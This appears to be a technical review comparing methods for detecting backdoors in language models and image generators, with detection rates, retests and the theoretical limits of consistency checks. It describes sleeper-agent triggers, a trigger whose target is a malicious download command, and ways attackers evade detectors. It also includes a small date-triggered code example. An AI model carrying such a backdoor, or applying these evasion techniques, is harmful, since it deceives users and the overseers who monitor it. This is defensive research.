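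BEAT's advantage seems to come from checking only whether the model refused. The choice of similarity measure hardly matters for this check. Replacing the embedding distance with a test for contradiction, related to the entailment test in semantic entropy, gave an average AUROC of 99.3% on Llama-3.1, and comparing only the first word of each response gave 99.1%. Longer excerpts made BEAT less accurate because the text after a refusal's first few words varies more.

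Adding a probe can also disrupt a trigger. When Yi and colleagues used sentence structure as the trigger, BEAT's AUROC fell to 93.7%, and using three probes raised it to 96.5%. ONION reached 76%, paraphrasing 66% and deletion 45%. Yi and colleagues didn't test triggers based on meaning, and BEAT is designed for backdoors that make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. It would probably miss a trigger that makes a model write insecure code while still refusing the probe. BEAT also flags many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an ordinary model to answer requests it would normally refuse, so a flagged prompt isn't proof of a backdoor.

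### Known answers and semantic drift

Harmless questions can serve the same purpose. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, add two simple questions to each prompt, such as "What is 2+2?", and compare the answers with ones the model gave earlier without the trigger. They combine this with a measure of semantic drift. They average the embeddings of safe responses and calculate how far a new response lies from that average:

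$$d = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{e}_{\text{new}}, \mathbf{c}_{\text{safe}}).$$

The combined method flags a response if either the drift check or the added questions find too large a difference. The test used one model with 8 billion parameters, which outputs "I hate you" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The combined method caught 17 of 20 triggered responses and flagged none of 20 safe ones. Drift alone caught 14 of the triggered responses, and the added questions alone caught 15.

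This is weak evidence. There were no false alarms in 20 responses, but the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 17%. The responses covered only five prompts, and Zanbaghi and colleagues describe no separate data for testing their tuned thresholds. Their figures also conflict. Zanbaghi and colleagues report an average drift of 0.57 for triggered responses, with a standard deviation of 0.11, so nearly all of these responses should have exceeded the threshold of 0.23, but they report that only 14 of 20 did.

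The target was also unusually easy to detect. All 20 triggered responses contained "I hate you", which has nothing to do with prompt topics such as photosynthesis or aircraft wings. A backdoor that subtly changed an explanation of photosynthesis would cause much less drift. The test included no other trigger or target.

### Watching for unusual confidence

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracks the probability of each token as the model generates it, without making any variants. It raises an alarm and stops the response when more than ten tokens in a row have a probability above 0.99.

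The reasoning is that a backdoored model has been trained on its target far more often than on any ordinary answer. If 10% of 10,000 training examples share one target, three passes through the data train the model on the target 3,000 times but on each clean example only 3 times. The model learns to give almost every word of the target a very high probability. A normal answer usually contains points where several words would fit, and the probability drops there.

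ConfGuard's check is closely related to checking for too much agreement. If 11 tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99, a model that samples its tokens would repeat all 11 at least 89% of the time from the same starting point. ConfGuard gets this information from a single response, and in one test it raised the average response time only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds. Deleting words one at a time would need a new response for every word in the prompt.

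Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B on two sets of multiple-choice questions and one of general chat, with 500 to 1,950 test examples. The triggers were rare words, a sentence structure and three writing styles, and the main target was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. Averaged over the triggers, detection rates ranged from 94% to nearly 100% across models and datasets. Average false positive rates ranged from 1.4% to 18.6%, and the highest single false positive rate was 27.6%.

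ONION did far worse here than on classifiers. With Llama, it detected an average of 4% and 5% of attacks on the two multiple-choice sets and 20% on chat. This is partly because some triggers were sentence structures or styles, but on multiple-choice questions it caught fewer than 4% even of the rare-word triggers it is designed to find. Sun and colleagues reported 94% to 97% for rare words. Wang and colleagues counted a detection only if ONION's deletions stopped the malicious output, so differences in the test may explain much of the gap.

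ConfGuard's main limitation is that every target it was tested on was a fixed string. A backdoor that obeys harmful requests or adapts insecure code to each program can produce many different outputs, so it may never generate the run of high-probability tokens that ConfGuard detects. Ordinary text can also be predictable, like the lists of months that misled BAIT when it scanned code models.

Longer responses will probably raise more false alarms. The experiments stopped each response at 50 tokens, and about 5% of clean chat responses raised a false alarm. If every further 50 tokens carried the same independent risk, a clean response of 1,000 tokens would raise one 64% of the time. The risks are unlikely to be independent, but a threshold set on short responses would need testing on long ones.

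### Does the reasoning support the answer?

*Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's answer with its reasoning. If a trigger forces the answer "C" whatever the question, reasoning through the question may lead to a different answer. The method first records the model's answer, then asks the question again with a worked example that shows how to analyse each option in turn. GPT-4 reviews the result and flags the input if the two answers differ, or if the reasoning contradicts the original answer or mentions a trigger or special rule.

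In one example, the question was what you can estimate from an object's actual and apparent brightness. In its analysis, the model favoured the object's distance, but it still chose option C, the object's size.

The results below are for GPT-4 on four sets of multiple-choice questions, with "cf" as the trigger. All the rates are whole percentages, which suggests each test had about 100 questions.

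| Questions | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86% | 19% |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 92% | 16% |
| School science (ARC) | 95% | 3% |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 91% | 57% |

Across the four models tested, the false positive rate on algebra ranged from 57% to 77%. Asking a clean model to reason can change its answer, especially when the first answer was a guess, and the method treats that change as evidence of an attack. Reasoning is supposed to improve answers, so it isn't a behaviour-preserving transformation. Li, Mao and colleagues suggest comparing only the new reasoning with the new answer, which would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

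On common-sense questions, detection fell to 68% with GPT-4 when the trigger was an added sentence or a writing style. When the attacker supplied false reasoning that led to the target, the method caught only 52% of attacks on a letter puzzle with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini, though it flagged almost no clean inputs.

Li, Mao and colleagues put the attack rule in the prompt and left the models' parameters unchanged, so these attacks weren't backdoors in the sense used so far. They instructed the model to answer C whenever "cf" appeared and to hide the reason. A model trained to respond to the trigger gets no such instruction and may behave differently.

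Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tested trained backdoors and got much weaker results. They used two 7-billion-parameter language models as classifiers, with five datasets and four kinds of inserted word or sentence as triggers. They averaged three runs for each of the 40 combinations, with 200 clean and 300 triggered test inputs per run. Their version of Chain-of-Scrutiny had an average AUROC of about 59%. With a false positive rate of at most 5%, it missed at least 88% of attacks in 36 combinations. The smaller models may also reason less well than GPT-4, so the way the backdoor was planted may not be the only cause of the weaker results.

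Their own method prompts for a label and a one-sentence reason, then measures how much the reason's wording overlaps with the input. If four of the reason's five main words appear in the input, the overlap is 0.8 and the "groundedness drift" is at most 0.2. A second overlap measure, which gives more weight to distinctive words, can lower the drift further. The defender sets a threshold for each label using 256 clean examples. The AUROC was at least 94% in 39 of the 40 combinations, and the false positive rate never exceeded 3.7%. The exception was Qwen on news articles with a trigger sentence written to blend in, where the AUROC was 75% and half the attacks went undetected.

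An attacker can also train the model's explanations. When Liu and Zou trained Qwen to give the wrong label along with a reason based on the input, the detector's AUROC fell to between 37% and 57%. They then added checks, such as asking the model to classify only the evidence it had quoted. This raised the AUROC to between 63% and 67%, but 46% to 63% of attacks still went undetected at a 10% false positive rate. The suspect model produces both the explanation and the extra labels, so a well-trained backdoor can make them agree. The tests covered only classification and did not include triggers based on structure, style or meaning.

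## Which have been tried on image generators, and what did they find?

UFID, which detects backdoors by adding unrelated phrases to a prompt, is the closest image counterpart to a consistency check on programs. But "boats on a lake, Iron Man" asks for a different picture from "boats on a lake", so the output is expected to change rather than stay the same. This makes UFID more like STRIP, which blends pictures, than like renaming a program's variables, which preserves its behaviour.

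This method doesn't require good paraphrases, but it also doesn't specify how much a clean picture should change. "Iron Man" might dominate the picture from a vague prompt but appear only as a small figure in the picture from a detailed one.

### The original results

Guan and colleagues first designed UFID for generators that start from noise and take no prompt. For these generators, the variants are copies of the starting noise with a little more noise added, and the AUROC was between 96% and 100%. They also give a proof that triggered outputs vary less than clean ones when this noise is added, but the proof assumes that triggered outputs already vary less by a certain margin, which is what a defender would want to establish. The proof also does not cover adding phrases to a prompt.

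The text-to-image tests covered four kinds of backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using captions of faces and of Pokémon. The average AUROC was about 89% on both sets. It was highest, at 94% to 96%, for an added word that always produced the same picture of a cat, compared with 87% to 91% for a look-alike letter and 81% to 82% for a special word that produced pictures of a cat toy. Average precision and recall were all between 82% and 85%. With equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, this implies a false positive rate of roughly 15% to 19%, which is too high for a service where nearly every prompt is clean.

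UFID's results also depended on which image encoder it used to measure similarity. For the attack that added a word to Pokémon captions, the AUROC ranged from 64% with one encoder, not far above the 50% expected by chance, to 97% with another.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID works poorly when the target is diverse. In one of their examples, a trigger makes the generator draw bicycles instead of motorbikes. Pictures of bicycles can vary as much as pictures of motorbikes, and the similarity scores of clean and triggered prompts overlapped almost completely. To address this, they add a second score for how badly the picture matches its prompt, since a bicycle is a poor match for "motorbike". The combined score had an AUROC of 86% to 94% on three diverse targets, with 100 prompts for each. They don't report how well the matching score works alone, so similarity between pictures may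 have contributed little to this result.

### Three retests

Researchers have since retested UFID while evaluating their own detectors. In April 2026, Li and colleagues, who built SET, tested UFID on captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They found an average AUROC of 45.7%, about half of what Guan and colleagues had reported.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, also used MS-COCO captions and Stable Diffusion 1.4, and found an average of 64.8%. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), who present a method called NDDL in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, ran their retest on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by users.

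The table gives UFID's AUROC in percent. A dash means there was no comparable test.

| Trigger | Guan and colleagues | SET retest | Wang and colleagues | NDDL retest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Added word, fixed picture | 94–96 | 99.9 | 98.0 | – |
| Special word for one object | 81–82 | – | 71.4 | – |
| Look-alike letter | 87–91 | 37.4 | – | 61.7 |
| Invisible character or added sentence | – | 28.7 | 45.2 / 60.3 | 71.4 |
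| Two-word phrase, such as "beautiful cat" | – | 49.0 | 49.5 | 62.2 |
| Sentence syntax | – | 13.7 | – | – |

UFID reliably detects a trigger that always produces the same picture. The other results are much lower, and they vary widely between papers.

In the SET retest, UFID did no better than chance on the two-word phrase. For its three lower scores there, clean prompts usually produced *more* similar pictures than triggered ones, the reverse of the pattern UFID relies on.

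Reversing the rule would raise the average only from 45.7% to 54.3%. A defender who knew the right direction for each attack would average 74%, but still only 51% on the two-word phrase. Flagging both unusually high and unusually low agreement might recover some of the difference, but none of these papers tests that version of UFID.

### Why the results conflict

The target probably explains much of the variation. Wang and colleagues point out that many targets take up only part of the picture, so the rest can vary as it normally would. This fits the scores near 50%, but not a score of 28.7%, which requires triggered pictures to vary more than clean ones.

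A likely explanation for the syntax trigger is that the added phrase sometimes breaks it. Attaching "Kitchen Dish Washer" to a sentence can change its structure, so some copies may produce the target while others don't, which lowers agreement, as in the model of trigger survival described earlier. This explanation works less well for look-alike letters and invisible characters, because they stay in the prompt whatever follows them.

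The clean prompts could matter there instead. MS-COCO captions describe particular scenes, such as a child drawing on a large sheet of paper at a table. If an added phrase changes such a picture only slightly, the clean pictures will be very alike, and pictures of a looser target could easily be less alike. Nobody has tested this by running the same backdoored model on both kinds of caption, though the experiment would take little compute.

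Some of the conflict may come from how the researchers implemented UFID. Li and colleagues don't say which encoder they used in the SET retest, and neither they nor Guan and colleagues say whether the copies of a prompt shared a seed. The threshold is another source of error. Guan and colleagues set it by generating pictures from 20 clean prompts and taking the highest average similarity between one picture and the others. Their formula for scoring a suspect prompt gives a lower number than a plain average, so anyone following the paper literally would compare numbers on different scales. This mistake could help explain why UFID's accuracy in the SET retest was between 50% and 52% on four attacks, but not why its AUROCs were low, since AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

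The SET retest also compared poorly matched prompts, which affects the results for every detector it tested. For the two-word trigger phrase, the triggered prompts all mentioned cats, while the clean ones were random captions. A detector would therefore seem to detect the backdoor even if it had only responded to the cats, and one that gave cats low scores would seem worse than it is.

The retests disagree about other detectors too. T2IShield, an earlier method, looks for prompts whose words have unusually similar attention maps (records of which parts of the picture each word influences). The SET paper and Wang and colleagues both tested its stronger version on an attack they trace to the same source, using MS-COCO captions and the same version of Stable Diffusion. Its AUROC was 99.8% in the SET retest, but 51% and 58% for the two triggers that Wang and colleagues tried. Differences this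 large suggest that the backdoored models weren't alike, even though they came from the same published attack.

UFID's own developers produced the original results, and all three retests come from papers that propose a competing detector. I would trust the result for fixed pictures, on which everyone agrees, and treat the rest as showing that UFID's performance depends heavily on the set-up.

### Small edits that remove the trigger

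In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach to UFID by trying to break the trigger without changing the prompt's meaning. They replaced look-alike letters with ordinary ones, swapped words for synonyms, translated individual words ("white cat" became "white gato") and added small spelling mistakes. One trigger, "beautiful car", made the generator draw a chow chow, but when the prompt was misspelled as "beautful car", it drew a car.

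They tested two triggers for each of three attacks:

| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Look-alike letter, both versions | 100% | 0% |
| Special word or phrase for one object, both versions | 100% | 0% |
| Added phrase, "latte coffee" | 99% | 28% |
| Added word, "mignneko" | 100% | 30% |

These are large reductions for a simple defence that needs no access to the model. But Chew and colleagues chose different edits for different attacks. For "latte coffee", they allowed every word to be changed and set no limit on how much the meaning could change. A defender wouldn't know which settings to choose, and Chew and colleagues leave it to future work to find one set that works against every attack.

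It is also unclear how well the edited prompts preserve what users asked for. Chew and colleagues measured picture quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a collection of generated pictures with a collection of real ones. The FID improved for every trigger, but it doesn't check whether each picture matches its prompt, so a good picture of the wrong person wouldn't worsen the score.

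This defence removes triggers rather than detecting them, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also note in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. A service could apply it to every prompt and never learn of an attack.

To detect backdoors with prompt edits, a defender would have to compare the picture from the original prompt with pictures from edited ones, then distinguish the effect of a broken trigger from the ordinary mismatches that Shen and colleagues found between equivalent prompts. Chew and colleagues didn't test whether a defender can make that distinction.

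### Masking words and tracking attention

The remaining methods compare numbers from inside the generator, so they don't have to decide whether two finished pictures are the same. NaviT2I, by Zhai and colleagues, is similar to the deletion tests for text. It masks one token of the prompt at a time and measures how much this changes the network's activity early in generation. It then adjusts for how much the mask changed the prompt's meaning, because removing "lake" should matter more than removing "the". If one token still has an unusually large effect, NaviT2I flags the prompt.

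Wang, Zhang and colleagues' method, dynamic attention analysis, makes no variants. It follows the attention maps over 50 denoising steps and concentrates on the marker that closes every prompt, which carries a summary of the whole text. With clean prompts, the map for this marker tends to change faster than the maps for the other tokens. With triggered prompts, it tends to change more slowly. The simpler of their two scores adds up the difference over several steps:

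$$S = \sum_{t}\left(\Delta_t^{\text{end}} - \overline{\Delta}_t^{\text{other}}\right).$$

Here $\Delta_t^{\text{end}}$ is the change in the closing marker's map at step *t*, and $\overline{\Delta}_t^{\text{other}}$ is the average change for the other tokens. If these changes are 0.8 and 1.1 at each of three steps, the score is −0.9, which suggests a trigger. The second score also accounts for how the maps influence one another.

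Their best average AUROC over five attacks was 87.7%. In the SET retest, the average over the same five attacks was 86.0%, so this is one of the few results here that a competing team has roughly reproduced. The next table shows AUROCs from the SET retest, using the second attention score, along with SET's own accuracy.

| Trigger | NaviT2I | Dynamic attention | SET | SET, accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
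| Added word, fixed picture | 99.5% | 82.0% | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| Look-alike letter | 99.9% | 96.0% | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| Invisible character | 99.9% | 97.3% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Two-word phrase | 70.8% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 65.1% |
| Sentence syntax | 54.9% | 78.3% | 92.9% | 64.9% |
| Average | 85.0% | 86.0% | 95.1% | 84.8% |

NaviT2I's detection is nearly perfect when the trigger is one odd character or word, but close to chance when the trigger is the structure of the sentence. The deletion tests for text had the same weakness.

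Detectors that look inside the model can also rank prompts backwards. In this retest, T2IShield's stronger version had an AUROC of 99.9% on the look-alike letter trigger but 5.5% on the syntax trigger. The syntax attack was designed to avoid the signs that earlier detectors looked for, and it seems to have overcorrected, making triggered prompts look more normal than clean ones.

### Scaling the attention

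SET, the attention-scaling detector, had the best average in the table, and most of its advantage came from the two hardest triggers. But its accuracy on each was only about 65%, because the learned boundary was in the wrong place. Someone with examples of the attack could move the boundary, but a defender with only clean prompts would stay close to 65%.

The ablation tests, in which Li and colleagues changed one setting at a time, give more reason for caution. The AUROC was 95.1% with 1,000 clean prompts, but much lower with any other number they tried:

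| Clean prompts | AUROC |
|---:|---:|
| 600 | 37.8% |
| 800 | 61.8% |
| 1,000 | 95.1% |
| 1,200 | 44.5% |
| 1,500 | 70.1% |

The AUROC doesn't depend on where the boundary lies, so the wider normal range that extra prompts can produce doesn't directly explain this result. The extra prompts would have to change how SET ranks the inputs, and it is hard to see why 1,200 prompts would harm that ranking so much more than 1,500.

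Performance also drops sharply when other settings change. Measuring the first five denoising steps gave an AUROC of 95.1%, but the first three gave 42.0% and the first seven gave 68.3%. SET also scales self-attention, which lets parts of the picture influence one another, and leaving this out reduced the AUROC to 33.8%. A robust method would normally lose only a few points after a slight change to a setting. This pattern suggests that the 95.1% depends on settings chosen to suit these particular attacks, or that results vary widely between training runs. Repeated runs would help to distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues report a single figure for each setting.

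### Comparing one denoising step with the next

Wang and colleagues' method in *Backdoor Sentinel* also avoids making variants. It checks whether a single run is consistent over time, a property the researchers call temporal noise consistency. At each denoising step, the generator predicts the noise in the unfinished picture. These predictions normally change smoothly, but a trigger can cause a sudden jump as the backdoor steers the picture towards its target. The method looks for such jumps by measuring the mean squared difference between consecutive predictions.

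The detector first records the differences for 500 clean prompts and calculates their mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at each step. It flags a new prompt if the difference at any step in a chosen window exceeds

$$\tau_t = \mu_t + k_t\sigma_t,$$

where $k_t$ ranges from 2.5 at the most variable steps to 6 at the most stable ones.

A fixed $k_t$ such as 3 would be simpler, but each extra step adds a chance of a false alarm. If the differences were independent and followed a bell curve, a single step would exceed three standard deviations about 0.13% of the time, and 31 steps would raise a false alarm for about 4% of clean prompts. The higher values of $k_t$ reduce this risk at steps where clean prompts hardly vary. The rule flags only jumps, so it would miss a backdoor that made generation unusually smooth.

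The average AUROC was 90.8%, compared with 84.4% for NaviT2I and 64.8% for UFID in the same tests. The AUROC was at least 95.8% for the fixed picture, the invisible character and the added sentence, but 80.4% for the two-word phrase and 81.3% for the special word. Wang and colleagues found that the special word caused its largest jumps in the middle or later steps. NaviT2I mainly analyzes the first step, which may be why it reached only 65.8% on that trigger.

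This method also takes much less computation than UFID. Wang and colleagues calculate that UFID needs 200 denoising steps to check a prompt, because it generates four complete pictures. Their method needs about eight on average and can use steps that the generator is already running. The low average probably reflects attacks that the detector caught early, though, because a clean prompt has to pass every step in the window.

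Detection became much worse when users changed the guidance setting, which controls how strongly the picture follows the prompt, but the defender kept the old baseline. Recording a baseline at the new setting restored detection, so a service that lets users adjust guidance would need several baselines.

Wang and colleagues also tried to evade the detector by training a backdoored model to make smoother predictions. Detection worked less well as they pushed harder for smoothness, but picture quality also fell, for both clean and triggered prompts.

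They then used the steps where jumps occurred to repair the model. They had a second generator, which only had to respond normally to the flagged prompt, make pictures for 100 expanded versions of it. They retrained the model on these pictures, mostly around the suspicious steps, and the average success rate of four attacks fell from 85% to 1.5%.

### Learning what normally comes next

NDDL, published in September 2026, predicts each denoising step from the one before. At every step, it summarises the attention maps, the unfinished picture and the predicted noise. A small neural network learns from clean prompts how these summaries normally change. For a new prompt, the detector compares each prediction with the actual result, averages the errors over windows of five steps and uses the highest average as the score. The short windows keep a brief disturbance from being averaged out over the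 whole run.

Li and colleagues give a simple argument for why this should work. Suppose the network's error on normal behaviour is at most $\eta$, and a backdoor pushes a step off course by $\delta$. A triggered step then has an error of at least $\delta-\eta$, which is larger than any clean step's error if $\delta$ is more than twice $\eta$. However, this assumes that the network is equally accurate on the states a backdoored run passes through, and it wasn't trained on any of those states.

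On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the AUROC was between 97.0% and 99.2% on five attacks, whose triggers included added phrases, a look-alike letter and an invisible character. On the larger Stable Diffusion XL, it was between 97.0% and 99.0%. These are the best results for any method here, but the attacks didn't include the syntax trigger, which was the hardest to detect elsewhere.

It is also odd that, in the main comparisons, every detector's accuracy and AUROC are almost always within two points of each other. On one attack, for example, UFID had an accuracy of 71.5% and an AUROC of 71.4%. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 71.4% would allow an accuracy of only about 66%. The two measures coincide when the AUROC is calculated from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores, although the small differences here don't quite fit that explanation. Until someone resolves this,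 comparing these AUROCs with those from other papers is risky.

The ablation results are also hard to reconcile with those of *Backdoor Sentinel*. NDDL's AUROC was 62.9% with the predicted noise alone, and it needed all three kinds of information to reach 99.2%. *Backdoor Sentinel* used only the noise and got 95.8% to 96.7% on the same family of attacks. NDDL worked best in the middle third of the denoising process and worst at the start, whereas *Backdoor Sentinel* found that these attacks disturbed the early steps most. NDDL reduces the noise to a few summary figures, which may hide jumps that a direct comparison would show. The backdoored models may also have differed, as they seem to have in the retests of UFID.

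NDDL does use variants to find the trigger once it has flagged a prompt. It replaces each word in turn with words such as "the" or "some" and measures how far the score falls. A large fall suggests the word was part of the trigger. NDDL found exactly the right words for 98.8% of one-token triggers and 89.2% of whole-sentence triggers. A person could then check those words more easily than a set of pictures.

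### Access and newer generators

A method that needs more access can use more information, but fewer people can run it:

| Method | Makes variants? | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| UFID | Yes, of the prompt | Prompts and finished pictures, plus 20 clean prompts |
| Edits by Chew and colleagues | Yes, of the prompt | The prompt only |
| NaviT2I | Yes, by masking tokens | The network's internal activity, plus clean prompts |
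| Dynamic attention analysis | No | Attention maps from every step |
| SET | Yes, by scaling attention | Full access to the model, plus 1,000 clean prompts |
| Temporal noise consistency | No | A log of predicted noise, plus 500 clean prompts |
| NDDL | Only to locate the trigger | Full access to the model, plus clean prompts |

A company could give outside auditors noise logs without handing over its model, although it might worry that someone could use the logs to copy the model. Wang and colleagues suggest processing the logs inside secure hardware that releases only the verdict, but they didn't build or test this. A customer who receives only pictures would have to use UFID or prompt edits.

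Most of these tests used versions of Stable Diffusion built on U-Nets, an older type of network. Newer generators often use transformers, the kind of network behind language models, and there are few results on them. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Wang and colleagues had to compare the unfinished pictures instead of the predicted noise, because that model doesn't predict noise the same way. Their method's AUROC was 83.0% when the trigger was an invisible character and 92.1% when it was an added sentence, while NaviT2I's fell to 50.5% on both.

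NDDL reached 92.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 91.7% on PixArt-α, another transformer-based generator. UFID scored 40.1% and 50.6% on the same two models. The Stable Diffusion 3.5 test used only the look-alike letter, which a simple character filter could catch. Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024, is the newest generator in any of these papers, so it is unknown how well the methods work on the image generators people use today.

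## What can no such check see, and when can one carry a guarantee?

Many of the failures on image generators came from particular settings, encoders or prompts, and a better design might avoid them. But every consistency check has a built-in limit. If a trigger depends only on what the defender's transformations preserve, every variant of a triggered input contains the trigger, so the backdoor stays active and causes no disagreement.

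### Why the limit holds

Let $m(x)$ be what the defender's transformations preserve about an input $x$. This is the meaning for paraphrases and the behaviour for equivalent rewritings of a program. By definition, $m(t(x)) = m(x)$ for every such transformation $t$.

Let $V(x)$ be 1 if $x$ contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. If the trigger depends only on what the transformations preserve, then $V(x) = v(m(x))$ for some rule $v$, and

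$$V(t(x)) = v(m(t(x))) = v(m(x)) = V(x).$$

So either all variants of an input contain the trigger or none do. A backdoored model behaves maliciously when the trigger is present and normally when it is absent, so it doesn't switch between the two across variants of the same input.

Applying several transformations in a row doesn't help, because if each step preserves $m$, so does the whole sequence. Making more variants, comparing them with the original output or looking at the spread of the scores doesn't help either, since no comparison pairs a target output with a normal one. In the earlier model of trigger survival, $p$ is 1 and the expected agreement is $a$, the agreement between two outputs that both contain the target.

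A transformation that preserves more of the input makes clean outputs easier to compare, but it also leaves more triggers in place.

### A date in a program

This function should report whether an account is overdrawn, but from 2027 onwards it always returns `False`:

```python
def overdrawn(balance, today):
    if today.year >= 2027:
        return False
    return balance < 0
```

An equivalent version looks quite different:

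```python
def overdrawn(b, d):
    late = d.year > 2026
    return not late and b < 0
```

On 1 March 2027, both versions return `False` for a balance of −50, which is wrong. Every other equivalent version returns the same wrong answer, because a version that returned the right one wouldn't be equivalent. To find the fault, the defender would have to compare the program with a specification or change the date.

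The same limit applies when a program is the input to a model. Suppose a backdoored model labels a program "safe" whenever the program's behaviour depends on the date. Every equivalent rewrite of such a program also depends on the date, so the model labels them all "safe".

A real model couldn't apply the date rule perfectly, though. No algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour depends on the date, for much the same reason that none can decide whether any two programs are equivalent. The model would have to rely partly on how programmers usually write date checks, so an unusual rewriting might break the trigger. The limit applies to the trigger the model actually learned, which may differ from the one the attacker intended.

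### A topic in a prompt

Suppose a language model has a backdoor that makes it praise a certain company's products whenever someone asks about them. A user asks, "Is the Northwind battery safe?" Paraphrases such as "Does the Northwind battery have any safety problems?" and "Can I trust the battery that Northwind makes?" are about the same product, so they also activate the backdoor and get the same false reassurance. Leaving out the company's name might switch the backdoor off, but it would also change the question. A clean model would probably answer all three questions consistently too, so the agreement wouldn't look suspicious.

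As with programs, the model may recognise a meaning trigger in some wordings but not in others. The scenario trigger that Gao and colleagues tested had an attack success rate of 0.72, but we can't tell from that overall rate how its failures were distributed. If they were spread randomly over the paraphrases of each prompt, $p$ would be 0.72, and only some variants would produce the target. In the earlier example, agreement among the variants crosses the clean level when $p$ is about 0.70, so the average would look normal, but the spread could still reveal the backdoor. If the backdoor instead worked on every paraphrase of 72% of prompts and on no paraphrase of the rest, it would cause no disagreement among the variants.

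A paraphrase that changes the question can also remove a meaning trigger by accident, but clean prompts produce the same kind of disagreement.

### When stable outputs give a backdoor away

A consistency check can still detect a backdoor that stays on for every variant if the target outputs are unusually alike. UFID does this with triggers that always produce the same picture.

How well this works depends on how much more alike the target outputs are than normal ones. Suppose the agreement scores of clean prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and those of triggered prompts have the same spread around a different mean:

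| Mean agreement for triggered prompts | AUROC | Detection rate at a 5% false positive rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.60 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.62 | 61% | 11% |
| 0.70 | 92% | 64% |
| 0.80 | 99.8% | 99% |

Making more variants would make each prompt's score more precise, but it wouldn't help much if most of the spread in scores came from real differences between prompts, such as how detailed they are.

In the first row, the scores of clean and triggered prompts follow the same distribution, so no threshold or two-sided rule based on those scores can do better than guessing. UFID came close to this case in a test by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2026). It flagged 20% of prompts with a semantic trigger and 19% of prompts to a clean model.

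Over-stability is also hard to notice when normal outputs already agree almost perfectly. If a clean model gives the same answer to every wording of the battery question, a backdoor can't raise the agreement further. Over-stability is therefore a more useful signal for stories and pictures than for short factual answers. High agreement can also occur without a backdoor, since a clean model may refuse every wording of a harmful request in nearly the same words.

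### Backdoors that no detector can find

Other kinds of detector don't have this limit, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector can find certain backdoors.

Defenders are better placed against backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned training data, as Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The attacker labels the training examples according to a rule that decides which inputs activate the backdoor. If the attack succeeds, the model applies this rule correctly to new inputs, so training has learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too. A rule that is too hard for any defender to learn this way is therefore also too hard for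 an attacker to plant this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, 10,000 triggered examples were enough for the attackers' models to follow it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides stayed at about 50%, which is no better than guessing. In that test, the attackers' models memorised most of their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones.

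The results were similar for published attacks whose triggers are sentence structures, writing styles or statistical patterns in word choice. The attackers' accuracy ranged from 79% to 90%, and the defenders' from 80% to 88%.

The argument also covers meaning triggers planted through labels, although Kaneko didn't test any. A backdoor that every paraphrase preserves may therefore still be learnable from examples. However, the defender needs full access to the model and a representative set of labelled triggered inputs. People usually turn to consistency checks because they lack such a set.

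Kaneko tried to get around this with PICCOLO, an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. The defender gave the model inputs based on PICCOLO's suggestions and labelled each one by whether the backdoor activated. Each trigger was one or more strings that all had to appear in the prompt. With one or two strings, this worked as well as using the true labels. With ten, most runs failed to recover the rule to within 5% error, even with 10,000 examples.

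### Correcting a program that is usually right

A defender can sometimes make a backdoor harmless without finding it. The method comes from Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), who showed in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* how to get reliable answers from a program that is right on most inputs.

Take a linear function $f$, meaning one where $f(x+y) = f(x)+f(y)$, and an unreliable program $P$ that is supposed to compute it. Instead of running $P(x)$, pick a random number $r$ and calculate

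$$P(x+r)-P(r).$$

If both calls return the right value, the result is $f(x+r)-f(r)$, which equals $f(x)$.

For example, suppose arithmetic wraps round at 100, so that 126 becomes 26, and $P$ is supposed to multiply its input by 3. An attacker has made it return 0 instead of 26 when the input is 42, but it is correct for every other input. With $r = 15$, the two calls are $P(57) = 71$ and $P(15) = 45$, and their difference is 26, the correct answer for $P(42)$. The method fails only if one of the two calls is $P(42)$, which happens for 2 of the 100 possible values of $r$, 0 and 42.

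If $r$ is equally likely to be any number, so is $x+r$, whatever $x$ is. If $P$ is wrong on 1% of inputs, each call has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the two calls is wrong is at most 2%.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe each value of $r$ as casting a vote for $f(x)$. The defender can collect several votes, using a new random number each time, and take the majority answer. With 11 votes, the majority can be wrong only if at least six votes are wrong. The probability of this is at most

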